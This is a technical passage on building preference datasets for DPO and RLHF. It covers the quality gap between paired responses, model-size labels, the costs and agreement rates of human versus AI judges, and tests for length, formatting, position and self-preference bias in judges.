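The difference also contains the teachers' errors. These do harm if they line up with the errors the student already has. Training initially helps if

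(a₊ − a₋)(1 − a₀²) > a₀ · (overlap between the student's errors and the difference in the teachers' errors)

where a₊, a₋ and a₀ are the cosines of the angles that the better teacher, the weaker teacher and the student make with the true vector. A student with 80 per cent accuracy has a cosine of 0.81, and teachers with 70 and 60 per cent have cosines of 0.59 and 0.31. The left-hand side is therefore 0.28 × 0.35, or about 0.10. It shrinks as the student gets better or as the teachers get closer to each other.

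Random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap on the right is usually small. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90 per cent of randomly drawn teacher pairs with these accuracies would improve the student, provided training stops before the teachers' errors build up. Randomness is the assumption least likely to hold for language models, since models trained on much the same text may well make the same mistakes.

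### How large a gap is enough

To test how the quality gap between paired responses affects DPO, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from each of the 21 possible pairs of seven Qwen 2.5 models, ranging from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored 10,000 responses from each model on a scale from 1 to 5. After DPO on each dataset, the Tülu model's average benchmark score rose with the gap between the paired models' scores until that gap reached about 0.55 points, then levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend.

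Two datasets made the model worse than it was before training, even though their chosen responses were excellent. The 72-billion-parameter model wrote these in both datasets, and the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected responses. During training, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely, a case of likelihood displacement. The team suspects that this does the most harm when both responses are much better than the policy's own, because training then makes good answers less likely.

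The team also compared the best result for each model that wrote chosen responses. With DPO, a better source helped until it was about as good as the Tülu model, then made little further difference. Supervised fine-tuning helped only when the source was stronger than the Tülu model, and results kept improving with stronger sources. Even so, DPO with chosen responses from the 3-billion-parameter model improved the Tülu model more than fine-tuning on responses from the 72-billion-parameter one.

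Reasoning tasks show a broadly similar pattern. In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Nemotron-8B, a reasoning model, on maths problems. Training it to prefer a 7-billion-parameter model's solutions to a 3-billion-parameter model's worked about as well as training it to prefer correct solutions by the much stronger DeepSeek-R1 to its incorrect ones. They then kept the 3-billion-parameter model's solutions as the rejected responses and took the chosen ones from increasingly capable models. Maths scores barely changed, but scores on science questions and coding rose steadily. This design raises both the quality of the chosen response and the quality gap between the two responses, so either could explain the improvement.

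Lee and colleagues also found that training on the 5,000 pairs with the largest gaps worked at least as well as training on all 16,500. The gap was the difference in a judge's ratings of how well each step of a solution followed from the previous one. Whether the final answer was correct mattered much less. The team used solutions from one 4-billion-parameter model to build four datasets, one for each combination of right and wrong answers in the preferred and rejected solutions. All four raised the average maths score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0. Preferring correct to incorrect solutions worked best, but preferring incorrect to correct ones also helped a little. The team concludes that the quality of the reasoning matters apart from the answer. The gain from reversed labels could also mean that some of the improvement has nothing to do with the gap.

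### Model size as a label

The Qwen recipe labels the larger model's response as better without checking it. Geng and colleagues tested this shortcut by having GPT-4o relabel their best dataset. The new labels agreed with the old ones on 80.5 per cent of pairs, and training on them gave an average score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for the labels based on model size. GPT-4o's labels gave a better score on TruthfulQA (62.4 against 57.7) but a worse one on AlpacaEval 2, probably because they led the model to write longer responses, which the length correction penalises.

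Size labels are less accurate on reasoning tasks than on search tasks. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) compares them with known correct answers. In about a fifth of the pairs, one response was right and the other wrong. The larger model's response was the correct one in 84.5 to 89.1 per cent of these pairs on search tasks but in only 66.3 to 66.8 per cent on reasoning tasks, a flip rate of about a third. Training a stronger model on one pairing, which preferred a 7-billion-parameter search model over its 3-billion-parameter version, lowered its score on a question-answering benchmark by 1.3 points.

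The larger model can also be worse in some respects. Qwen 2.5 3B is easier to jailbreak than the 1.5-billion-parameter version, with an average resistance score of 57.6 compared with 71.1. Training the Tülu model on the pairs that gave the best general results reduced its resistance from 90.1 to 74.7. Training it on the original Tülu 3 data reduced resistance to 79.1, so the weak pairs were responsible for only part of the drop. Training it to prefer the 1.5-billion-parameter model's responses to those of the 0.5-billion-parameter model reduced resistance only to 89.2.

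A single pair of models also leaves traces of style. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, consider how well a classifier could guess the label from a single feature that has nothing to do with quality. If the two models write independently, its accuracy is

½ + ½ · |p₊ − p₋|

where p₊ and p₋ are the shares of chosen and rejected responses with the feature. If the larger model uses bullet points in 80 per cent of its responses and the smaller one in 30 per cent, the classifier is right 75 per cent of the time. More prompts from the same two models don't reduce this figure. With a pool of models, the one that uses more bullet points is sometimes the chosen one and sometimes the rejected one, so the differences partly cancel. They don't cancel fully if stronger models in general use more bullet points.

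Curci and colleagues took a preference dataset built with many models and a judge, and regenerated its responses using one pair of models at a time. Training on the original data raised the average score of OLMo2-1B-SFT, a small open model, on four benchmarks by 4.80 points, while the single-pair versions lowered it by 0.14 points on average. Of six other models tested, data from one Qwen pair lowered the scores of three and gave the other three little or none of the improvement they got from the original data. Using more generators, still without a judge, partly closed the gap with the original data for most of the models tested.

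This conflicts with the earlier result, in which one Qwen pair matched the Tülu 3 data and a repeat with OLMo-2-7B-SFT matched that model's own preference data, at 55.0 against 54.8. The two studies differ in both the models they trained and the pairs that generated the responses, so it is unclear which difference matters. For now, size labels are best treated as an easy option to test on a small scale, preferably with several pairs of models.

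### Experiments that hold one side fixed

Pan and colleagues reach a different conclusion about quality and gap. They also trained the Tülu 3 SFT model, using prompts from UltraFeedback and from Open Assistant 2, a set of volunteer-written conversations. Each prompt had five responses, taken from the original datasets and from Mistral models, and a reward model ranked them from best to worst.

With UltraFeedback prompts and the best response always chosen, the length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 score was 33.6 when the rejected response was the second best and 36.5 when it was the worst. With the worst response always rejected, the score rose from 25.8 to 36.5 as the chosen response improved from second worst to best. The average gap between the two responses also grew in this second comparison, from 3.6 to 7.6 points on the reward model's scale, so it doesn't isolate the effect of the chosen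 response's quality. However, the wider gap is unlikely to explain most of the 10.7-point rise, because in the first comparison the gap grew even more, from 2.3 to 7.6, and the score rose by only 2.9 points.

Another set of datasets separates the two more clearly. The table lists them from best to worst average chosen score. Only the differences between the scores are meaningful.

| Average chosen score | Average rejected score | Gap | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
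|---|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | −6.53 | 3.54 | 33.0 |
| −2.98 | −4.90 | 1.92 | 31.6 |
| −3.56 | −8.08 | 4.51 | 29.2 |
| −3.56 | −4.90 | 1.34 | 28.4 |
| −5.16 | −8.61 | 3.45 | 24.3 |
| −6.59 | −8.08 | 1.49 | 21.3 |

The AlpacaEval score falls whenever the chosen score does, while the gap moves up and down. The second and fourth rows have the same rejected responses, and chosen responses that score 0.58 higher add 3.2 points on AlpacaEval. The first and second rows have the same chosen responses, and rejected responses that score 1.63 lower add 1.4 points. If only the gap mattered, lowering the rejected score should have helped more, because it widens the gap almost three times as much.

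### Explaining the disagreement

The strength of the starting model cannot explain the conflict on its own, because both teams trained the same one. How the chosen responses compare with the model's own may matter, however. Geng and colleagues found that the quality of the chosen responses stopped mattering once they were about as good as the model's own. Many UltraFeedback responses come from weak models of 2023 or earlier, so the poorer chosen responses in Pan and colleagues' experiments may have been below that level, where both teams would expect quality to matter. This would not explain why the score kept rising at the top of the range, from 30.9 with the second-best response chosen to 36.5 with the best. Testing whether the poorer responses were below that level would require scoring the Tülu model's own responses on the same scale.

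The range of gaps explains more. Geng and colleagues found that the benefit of widening the gap levels off, and the datasets of Pan and colleagues may lie mostly beyond that point. More than tripling the gap, from 1.34 to 4.51, with the same chosen responses added only 0.8 points. The two scales are not comparable, so a gap of 0.55 on GPT-4o's scale has no known equivalent on the reward model's. In the table from Xiao and colleagues, the score rises steeply while the gap is narrow and then hardly changes.

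The choice of benchmark matters too. Pan and colleagues base their conclusion mainly on AlpacaEval 2, while Geng and colleagues average 11 benchmarks. The next table separates AlpacaEval from Pan and colleagues' other four benchmarks, which cover school maths, general knowledge, precise instruction-following and truthfulness. In the rows for a better chosen response, that response improves from second worst to best, and in the rows for a worse rejected response, that response drops from second best to worst.

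| Prompts | Change | AlpacaEval 2 | Average of the other four |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | Better chosen response | +10.7 | +2.9 |
| UltraFeedback | Worse rejected response | +2.9 | +2.2 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Better chosen response | +5.7 | +2.4 |
| Open Assistant 2 | Worse rejected response | +1.3 | +0.3 |

On the UltraFeedback prompts, most of the advantage of better chosen responses disappears when AlpacaEval is excluded. On the Open Assistant prompts the advantage remains, mainly because of instruction-following. One possible reason for AlpacaEval's sensitivity is that its judge and the reward model that ranked the responses score similar styles highly, so a policy that copies the style of highly ranked responses does well on AlpacaEval, whereas benchmarks with fixed answers don't reward style.

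Together, the experiments suggest that the gap between the chosen and rejected responses matters mainly up to a threshold. Below it, even excellent chosen responses may not help, as the pairs from the 72- and 32-billion-parameter models show. Above the threshold, widening the gap adds little, and improving the chosen responses is more promising, particularly if the goal is to score well with a judge in open-ended conversation. The threshold's position is uncertain because no one has yet varied the gap and the quality of the chosen responses independently across several starting models and a broad set of benchmarks.

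### A rule for pairing

The chosen response should be among the best candidates, and the rejected one should be an ordinary poor response. With four to eight candidates, the developer can pair the best with the worst, because the worst of so few is rarely bizarre. With dozens or hundreds, the developer can pair the best with the worst of five random candidates. A chosen response that scored about two standard deviations above the mean worked roughly as well as the best one, so a developer who suspects that the reward model overrates the responses it scores highest can skip the top one with little loss in performance.

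The gap between the two responses' scores should be at least two or three standard deviations, and it should also meet an absolute minimum, like the LLM-jp team's two points out of ten. If all the responses to a prompt are equally good, their scores still differ slightly, and a pair two standard deviations either side of the mean reflects only noise in the reward model. The absolute minimum removes such prompts.

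When the two responses' scores are too close, the training loss stays near its starting value of 0.69, as happened when Xiao and colleagues paired the best response with one that scored two standard deviations above the mean. A second judge will often reverse the labels on such close pairs, and training may lower the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses while hardly widening the margin between them.

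A gap that is too large is harder to notice because the training figures look good. The loss falls quickly and the policy separates nearly every pair, but its win rate on new prompts stalls or drops. Curci and colleagues saw larger margins and higher accuracy on single-pair data, even though it produced worse models. One simple check is to train a classifier on length and formatting alone. If it can usually pick out the chosen response, the policy can use the same shortcut. It also helps to read a few dozen rejected responses. If many are garbled or cut short, the developer should replace them with complete answers that are still worse than the chosen ones.

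## Choosing between human and AI judges

The judge who labels a pair may be a crowd worker, an expert, a prompted language model or a reward model, and many projects combine them. The most obvious difference is price. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) estimated the cost of comparing two summaries of a Reddit post. At GPT-4's prices at the time, an 830-token prompt and a 61-token explanation cost just under 3 cents. They ran every comparison with the summaries in both orders, which brought the cost to 6 cents. A commercial labelling service charged about 67 cents for a person to read the same text. Both prices are out of date, and the human one leaves out the cost of training labellers or hiring experts. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) found a wider gap in *AlpacaFarm*, where AI labels cost $6 per 1,000, about a fiftieth of the human price.

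People are also slower. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) built a large preference dataset with fewer than 20 trained annotators. Each pair took ten seconds to five minutes and cost 10 to 70 cents, and the team completed 2,000 to 3,000 pairs a week. At that pace, 100,000 labels would take about nine months. A language model can judge the same number of pairs in parallel. A reward model is cheaper still because it doesn't write an explanation.

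A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, though the score may be wrong. A prompted language model may change its verdict when the developer rewords the prompt or swaps the order of the two responses. In *Grounding Language Models in Speech Does Not Fix "AI Flavor"* (2026), a very small study, the judge gave the same verdict in both orders on about 80 per cent of 382 pairs, and the researchers used only those pairs. People are also inconsistent, and different people want different things from an answer.

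The judges also differ in what they can check. Crowd workers can tell whether an answer is clear and useful to an ordinary reader, but most can't check a proof or a legal argument. Experts can check these within their own field. A language model with a search engine and a way to run code can check many facts and programs. Liu and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of their objective pairs involved fact-checking, maths, code or specialist knowledge, and that models with tools handled these much more efficiently than people alone. A reward model has no tools and relies on patterns it learned from earlier labels.

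### Pairwise labels, scores and rubrics

A pairwise label is the easiest to give, because the judge only has to pick the better response. But it doesn't record whether both responses are good or both are bad. When Lee and colleagues had people evaluate the safety of their trained models, many responses were equally safe, so they had each one labelled separately as harmless or harmful. Pairwise judging also takes many comparisons when there are many candidates.

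A language model can supply a more informative pairwise label if the developer uses its probabilities instead of its answer. Lee and colleagues asked their judge to output "1" or "2" and recorded the probability of each. If response A gets 0.7 when it comes first and 0.5 when it comes second, the label is the average, 0.6 in favour of A, and the reward model learns to predict 0.6. The standard DPO loss can't use this information, so a developer would have to treat this pair the same as one labelled 0.99.

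Absolute scores need only one judgement per response, and the developer can then build any pair from them. But the scores lose fine distinctions, because two responses that both score 8 are rarely equally good. Lee and colleagues reduced this problem by averaging over the judge's probabilities, so that a 60 per cent chance of a 7 and a 40 per cent chance of an 8 gives 7.4. Scores from different judges are also hard to compare. If a strict judge gives the better response 6 and a lenient one gives the worse response 8, the label will favour the worse response. Liu and colleagues chose pairwise labels because they couldn't hold people and several language models to one standard.

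A rubric breaks quality into written criteria. This makes it easier to see why a response won, but the label doesn't reflect anything the criteria leave out, and somebody has to decide how much each criterion counts. More detailed instructions don't always help. When Lee and colleagues gave their judge definitions of coherence, accuracy and coverage, its agreement with people on summaries rose from 76.1 to 77.4 per cent. On helpful conversation, detailed instructions changed it from 67.8 to 67.6 per cent.

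### How often judges agree

The table shows how often people agree with each other and with AI judges.

| Task | Sample | People with people | AI judge with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarising Reddit posts | 3,000–4,000 pairs | 73–77% | 78% (PaLM 2 L) |
| Helpful conversation | 3,000–4,000 pairs | – | 69% (PaLM 2 L) |
| Harmless conversation | 3,000–4,000 pairs | – | 72% (PaLM 2 L) |
| Answering engineering and cooking questions | 60 items per subject, 3 annotators | 69–77% | 62–80% (GPT-5-nano) |

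The first three rows come from Lee and colleagues, and the last comes from Karouzos and colleagues' study of domain shift. Dubois and colleagues found the same pattern for general instructions, where GPT-4 agreed with people 65 per cent of the time and people agreed with each other 66 per cent of the time.

The comparison in the summarisation row favours the AI judge. Lee and colleagues kept only pairs on which the original labeller had been confident, which are presumably easier, while the human figure is an earlier team's estimate for the whole dataset. The last row covers only 60 items, so an agreement rate of 70 per cent has a margin of error of about 12 points either way. That is too wide to show whether the model agrees with people more or less than people agree with each other.

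Agreement between AI and human judges depends heavily on the model and the prompt. On summaries, it was 78.0 per cent with the largest PaLM 2 model, 73.8 per cent with a smaller one and 62.7 per cent with the smallest. Asking for an explanation before the verdict raised agreement slightly. Sampling 16 explanations at a temperature of 1.0 and averaging the verdicts lowered it from 78.0 to 72.8 per cent, possibly because explanations sampled at that temperature were worse.

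### Why agreement cannot show that a judge is better than people

Suppose a labeller picks the better response 85 per cent of the time, and everyone's mistakes are independent. Two such labellers agree on 0.85² + 0.15², or 74.5 per cent, of pairs. For a judge with accuracy q, the rate of agreement with one of them is

agreement = 0.85q + 0.15(1 − q)

An agreement rate of 78 per cent would therefore mean that the judge is right 90 per cent of the time, which is more often than the labeller.

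This conclusion depends on the judge and the labeller making mistakes independently. A judge that is right only 80 per cent of the time would also agree with the labeller on 78 per cent of pairs if both were wrong on 6.5 per cent of them, rather than the 3 per cent expected by chance. Shared mistakes are likely, because language models learn from human writing and often from human preferences.

Ranking judges by how often they agree with human labellers can put a worse judge above a better one. Suppose labellers choose the correct answer in 80 of 100 pairs and a fluent but wrong answer in the other 20. A judge that always chooses the correct answer agrees with them on 80 pairs, while a judge that makes the same 20 mistakes agrees on all 100.

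A test can show that a judge is better than people only if its correct answers don't depend on people's preferences, such as the result of running a program. JudgeBench tests judges this way, using pairs of responses to knowledge, reasoning, maths and coding tasks. Liu and colleagues report that GPT-4o was right on 59.8 per cent of the pairs and o3-mini, a reasoning model, on 86.2 per cent at its highest effort setting. On a private set of human judgements, GPT-4o agreed with people 74.3 per cent of the time. A developer who measured only that agreement could overestimate how well GPT-4o checks correctness.

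A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how people produced the reference labels. Liu and colleagues relabelled their own human-verified pairs by several methods. People without AI tools matched the reference on 81 per cent of objective pairs, compared with 93 per cent for a method that combined language models, human curation and similar labelled examples. But the original annotators had also used AI tools, so the comparison favours methods that resemble theirs.

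### Training on human and AI labels

A more useful test is to label the same pairs both ways and train a policy on each set of labels. Lee and colleagues did this to study reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which dates from 2022, when Anthropic used a mixture of human and AI labels. They had PaLM 2 L relabel pairs from public datasets of human preferences on summaries, helpful conversation and harmless conversation. They then trained a reward model on each set of labels, used each model to train a small PaLM 2 policy by reinforcement learning, and had people judge the results.

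People preferred summaries from the policy trained on AI labels to those from the starting model 71 per cent of the time, and summaries from the policy trained on human labels 73 per cent of the time. For helpful conversation, the figures were 63 and 64 per cent. In direct comparisons, neither policy had a significant advantage. On safety, 88 per cent of responses from the policy trained on AI labels were harmless, compared with 76 per cent for human labels and 64 per cent for the starting model. Both trained policies wrote longer summaries than the starting model, and correcting for length lowered their win rates to 59 and 61 per cent but left them close.

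Reward models trained on human labels predicted held-out human preferences more accurately than those trained on AI labels: 79.3 against 74.2 per cent for summaries, and 76.0 against 67.8 per cent for helpful conversation. The human-trained models had an advantage on this test because the test labels came from the same source as their training labels, but the advantage didn't carry over to the policies.

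A weak judge also worked surprisingly well. The smallest PaLM 2 model agreed with people on only 62.7 per cent of pairs, yet people preferred the policy trained with its labels to the starting model 68 per cent of the time. The difference from the large judge's 71 per cent was not statistically significant. Using the small model's scores directly as rewards, without a separate reward model, raised the win rate to 74 per cent. Training a reward model on both human and AI labels brought no gain over human labels alone.

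Dubois and colleagues built AlpacaFarm so that researchers could test training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. They collected human and AI labels for pairs of responses to the same 10,000 instructions and compared eleven methods under each. The rank correlation between the two sets of results was 0.98, or 0.94 when they left out models they had not trained themselves. A single GPT-4 prompt agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, but its labels were too regular to reproduce the way a policy trained on human labels gets worse when it exploits a reward model's errors for too long. The researchers therefore used 13 combinations of model and prompt and reversed a quarter of the labels at random. This makes AlpacaFarm good evidence about which methods work, but it doesn't tell us which labels would produce the best model.

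*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) compared whole datasets instead of labels, by training the same starting model on various public preference datasets. The best results came from AI-labelled data with separate ratings for different aspects of quality, as in UltraFeedback. Better data improved instruction-following and truthfulness by up to 8 per cent, more than replacing DPO with PPO did. But the datasets had different prompts and responses as well as different judges, so the judges may not explain the ranking.

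Liu and colleagues made a similar comparison by training one reward model on each of several dozen public datasets. Their results show how much the ranking depends on the test.

| Training data | Who labelled it | Average of seven benchmarks | Predicting Chatbot Arena votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | GPT-4 | 68.8 | 64.4 |
| HelpSteer3 | Human annotators | 68.2 | 65.5 |
| Chatbot Arena, 100,000 conversations | Members of the public | 61.7 | 69.4 |

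Arena votes, which come from the public, gave a poor average but the best predictions of other public votes. Human annotators' labels did nearly as well as GPT-4's on average, so using human judges doesn't explain the Arena votes' low average.

Few later studies have trained policies on the same pairs labelled by different judges. Geng and colleagues compared GPT-4o labels with model-size labels, but didn't include human judges. Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *RLTHF*, come closer to a comparison with people. They start with a language model's labels for two public datasets, then have people correct the most doubtful-looking ones. They report that this matched the quality of full human labelling with 6 to 7 per cent of the human work, and that DPO on the corrected data produced better models than DPO on human labels. The result supports combining the two sources, but it doesn't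 show that AI labels are better on their own. The method also selects which pairs to trust, which could account for some of the gain.

*Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability* (2025) reports that DPO gave better results with preference pairs from a 32-billion-parameter judge the researchers had trained than with pairs from GPT-4o. Each judge picked the two best and two worst of 16 responses to each prompt, so the two policies learned from different responses as well as different preference labels.

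### Routing each pair to a person or a model

If people and models are good at judging different pairs, a developer can try to send each pair to the better judge. In *Hybrid Preferences*, Miranda and colleagues (2024) learned from past results which pairs are worth a human label. They first collected MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs with both human and AI labels. They then made many versions of the dataset, each using human labels for a different selection of pairs and AI labels for the rest, and trained a reward model on each version.

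Next, they fitted a model that predicts a reward model's benchmark score from the kinds of pairs that received human labels. Its inputs include how similar the two responses are, how much expertise the prompt requires and whether the prompt raises safety concerns. For a new dataset, the developer generates many ways of dividing the pairs between people and AI judges, predicts the score for each and picks the division with the highest predicted score. People then label only the pairs assigned to them.

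The resulting mixtures of human and AI labels trained better reward models than either source alone, including in simulations on three other datasets. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity. This may be because models already handle simple requests well, while very complex ones are hard for people too.

The method takes a lot of work to set up, because somebody has to label thousands of pairs twice and train many reward models before the routing can begin. It also optimises a benchmark score, so if the benchmark gives too much weight to safety, for example, the router will send too many safety prompts to people.

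### Human guidance for AI labels in Skywork-Reward-V2

Liu and colleagues use human labels mainly to guide AI judges. They collected 40 million existing preference pairs, mostly with AI-written responses, and kept 26 million after checking the labels. People verified fewer than 500,000 pairs.

In the first stage, language models write notes on each pair. The notes give the type of task, how objective and controversial the choice is, what a good answer needs and how to judge this particular pair. Annotators read the notes and may use search engines, language models and code, but they make the final decision themselves. Their labels form a trusted set. The team then repeats the following steps eight times:

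1. They train a reward model on AI-labelled pairs and test it on the trusted set.
2. They look for new pairs that resemble the ones the reward model got wrong or was unsure about. If it gave the correct answer a probability p of 0.5 or less, they retrieve eight similar pairs. Otherwise they retrieve 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which means four pairs at a probability of 0.6 and one at 0.9.
3. For each new pair, they find similar human-labelled pairs and put them in the prompt as examples. Several language models then judge the pair repeatedly, and the team combines their verdicts.
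4. They add the new human and AI labels to the data.

The second stage covers the remaining tens of millions of pairs without further human work. The team trains another reward model on human-verified labels alone, then uses both reward models to decide which existing labels to keep. It consults the language models when the label and the best reward model disagree.

To find out which parts mattered, the team tested variations of a single round. Filtering new data with AI judges alone raised the average benchmark score by only 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the AI judges' prompts brought a gain of 0.9 points. Another experiment varied the help annotators received.

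| Human labelling method | Reward model's average score |
|---|---|
| No new data | 71.0 |
| Annotators see only the conversation and responses | 71.4 |
| With AI-written notes | 72.1 |
| With notes, search engines, language models and code | 74.2 |

Human judgement alone added 0.4 points, which is within the variation of up to 0.6 points that Liu and colleagues found between the data subsets in this experiment. Most of the benefit came from giving people guidelines and the means to check facts. A developer who pays for quick human opinions should therefore not expect the gain that the team got from careful verification.

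The advantage of human guidance grew over the eight rounds. The guided version reached 79.0, while a version that used only language models and a reward model reached 74.2. Reinforcement learning with the finished reward model also gave Llama-3.1-8B a higher average on four tests of conversation and instruction-following, at 40.9 compared with 34.4 for the better of two older Skywork reward models. The new reward model had much more training data as well as better labels, so this comparison doesn't isolate the human contribution. The AI judges in the early rounds were models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B, and stronger ones might need less guidance.

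### When human labels are worth the cost

Human labels are hardest to replace when the goal is to learn what a particular group of people wants. For example, there is no outside check on whether customers prefer a formal or a friendly tone. In the relabelling test by Liu and colleagues, AI judges alone matched the reference on 63 per cent of subjective pairs, and people without AI tools matched it on 76 per cent. The gap was smaller on objective pairs, where AI judges matched the reference on 75 per cent and people on 81 per cent.

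A small sample of human labels is also worth buying to check the AI labels. At the 2023 prices above, 100,000 AI labels cost $6,000, and 1,000 human labels add $670. With that sample, the developer can estimate the agreement rate between human and AI labels to within about three percentage points. The developer can also find out whether a judge is applying the wrong criteria before training on its labels, and can then use the human-labelled pairs as examples in the judge's prompt.

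Experts are worth their higher price when a mistake could do serious harm and no program can detect it. Lee and colleagues recommend treating carefully trained experts as the standard in medicine, law and employment. For maths with known answers or code with good tests, an automatic check is cheaper than an expert and usually more reliable.

Replacing all AI labels with quick crowd judgements is harder to justify. At the same prices, one human label costs as much as 11 AI labels, and the trained policies in the RLAIF experiments were about equally good. Some pairs aren't worth labelling at all. Liu and colleagues found many in which both responses asked the user to clarify a vague question and differed only in wording. When an annotator couldn't decide between two responses, the team discarded the pair without sending it to an AI judge.

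## Testing a judge for accuracy and bias

A judge can make random mistakes, or it can consistently favour a particular feature. Random mistakes shrink the margins a model learns, but they preserve the order of two responses as long as correct labels outnumber wrong ones. A systematic bias can reverse the order, and collecting more labels then only reinforces the wrong order.

Suppose the longer of two responses is slightly worse, with a true margin of −0.5. An unbiased judge picks the longer response 38 per cent of the time. If the judge adds 0.8 for length, the margin becomes +0.3 and the judge picks the longer response 57 per cent of the time. With 100 labels on pairs like this, the longer response has about a 92 per cent chance of winning a majority, and with 1,000 it is almost certain to. A judge with no length bias that reversed a fifth of its labels at random would pick the longer response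 43 per cent of the time, giving a learned margin of about −0.3, which is too small but has the right sign.

DPO then amplifies the mistake. When β is 0.1, a margin of +0.3 makes the odds of the longer response 20 times as high as in the reference model, while correct labels would have divided them by about 150.

Overall accuracy can hide a bias towards longer responses. Suppose two judges each label 900 of 1,000 pairs correctly, and the longer response is better in half of the pairs. If the first judge errs at random, it chooses the longer response in about 500 pairs. If all of the second judge's errors favour length, it chooses the longer response in 600. If length is the only feature a policy can use to tell the responses apart, DPO with a β below 1 widens that 60–40 split further.

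### Telling bias from quality

A judge that often prefers longer answers may be right, because longer answers may contain more. The cleanest test therefore changes one feature of a response and keeps the rest the same. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) includes prompts that tell a language model how to make such changes. One prompt turns a response into a broad overview of many things without detail. Another makes a response more concrete by going deeper into one aspect, while keeping it about as long as the vague version. If a judge prefers the vague version, length can't be the reason.

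It also helps to measure bias only on pairs that the judge labels correctly. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) does this because a test that only looks for inconsistent verdicts can't distinguish bias from ordinary mistakes. For example, suppose a judge gets 400 of 500 pairs right. The developer pads the worse response in each of the 400 with repetition, and 60 verdicts flip. Some would have flipped after any rewording, so the developer also paraphrases the worse responses without lengthening them, and 12 verdicts flip. Padding then accounts for about 48 flips, or 12 per cent of the 400 pairs.

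Fitting a regression to existing labels takes less work because no responses need rewriting. The regression estimates how much a response's chance of winning varies with each feature when the other features stay the same. The result is only a correlation, since longer responses, for example, may also differ in ways that nobody measured.

### Length and style

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) used this kind of regression to compare how people and four open-weight models judged answers to scientific questions. Three were general models (Llama 3.3, Gemma 3 and Qwen3), and the fourth, Skywork-Critic, was trained specifically to judge.

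On ResearchQA, a set of 169 pairs labelled by specialists, increasing a response's length advantage by one standard deviation raised its chance of winning by 9.1 percentage points with Llama as the judge, 11.2 with Gemma and 5.9 with Qwen. Skywork-Critic showed no significant length preference. The specialists favoured longer answers more strongly than any of these judges, by 21.4 points. On SciArena, a much larger set, people had no significant length preference, yet Gemma and Qwen strongly favoured longer answers. A length preference that is too strong for one set of questions may be too weak for another, so developers need human labels from their own task to decide how much to correct it.

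Telling the judge to disregard length is unlikely to be enough. When Hou and colleagues added such an instruction, at least 97 per cent of each judge's decisions stayed the same.

Changing the data is more dependable. In the opening example, the bonus of 0.8 disappears if the two responses are equally long, which is why limits on the length ratio, like the LLM-jp team's, reduce the bias. A developer who would lose too many pairs to such a limit can balance them by length instead. In the example of the second judge, 600 chosen responses were longer than the rejected ones and 400 were shorter. Dropping 200 of the 600 at random leaves 400 of each, so length no longer predicts the label, though about 67 of the remaining 800 labels are still wrong. With a reward model, the developer can also estimate how many points the model adds per hundred words and correct every score for the response's length.

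The judge also needs to be tested for formatting bias, because DPO can amplify a small difference in headings between the chosen and rejected responses until the model writes almost nothing but headings. The developer can convert lists and headings into plain paragraphs and see whether the verdict changes. If it does, and formatting doesn't matter to the task, the judge can compare plain-text versions of the responses.

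Text attached to a response also affects a judge's rating. *BiasScope* (2026) describes judges that rate identical content differently when it is labelled with the name of a well-known model or with a note that experts have polished it. The developer can test for these effects by attaching false names or notes to some responses, and can prevent them by removing all such text before judging. The positive or negative tone of a response can also influence the rating.

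### Position

Many prompted judges favour a response because of its position in the prompt, often the first. The size of the effect depends on the model and the task. In the small study of "AI flavour" mentioned earlier, swapping the order of the responses changed the judge's verdict on about a fifth of the pairs.

The standard test for position bias is to judge every pair of responses twice, once in each order. Suppose the verdict changes for 40 of 200 pairs. If the judge picked whichever response came first in 34 of those 40, it has a position bias. If it picked the first response in 20 and the second in the other 20, the changes are ordinary noise.

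Judging each pair in both orders also corrects most of the bias. Suppose the true margin is 0.5 and the judge adds 1 to whichever response comes first. The better response has a margin of 1.5 when it is first and −0.5 when it is second, which average to the true margin of 0.5. Averaging the two probabilities instead gives 0.60, equivalent to a margin of about 0.4, which still favours the better response but slightly understates the gap. If the judge gives only a verdict, the developer can drop the pairs on which the two verdicts differ. Most of these are close pairs, which are of little use for DPO.

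A developer who can collect only one judgement per pair should randomise the order of the two responses, so that position bias acts as random noise. Always putting one model's responses first is the worst arrangement, because the bias then favours the same model throughout the dataset.

Scoring each response separately avoids the issue of order, but it may give a different result from comparing them directly. In *FairJudge*, Yang, Feng and colleagues (2026) show cases in which a judge scores one response higher but prefers the other in a direct comparison. They train a judge to be consistent between scoring and comparison, and when the order changes. It first learns to follow written criteria, then DPO teaches it to prefer judgements that don't change with the order, length or format of the responses. Finally, reinforcement learning rewards it when its scores and comparisons agree. The 8-billion-parameter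 version agreed with human labels on 76.8 per cent of one test set, compared with 69.6 per cent for the model it started from. Without the DPO stage, agreement was 75.7 per cent. Accuracy is only an indirect measure of bias, so a developer who uses a judge like this should still swap the order of the responses and count how many judgements change.

### A judge's own text and that of related models

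*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) defines self-preference as a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over those of other models. A high win rate for the judge's own text does not prove self-preference because, as *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, that text may be better. A fair test needs an outside measure of quality, such as known answers or careful human labels. The developer can then check whether the judge makes more mistakes in favour of its own responses than against them.

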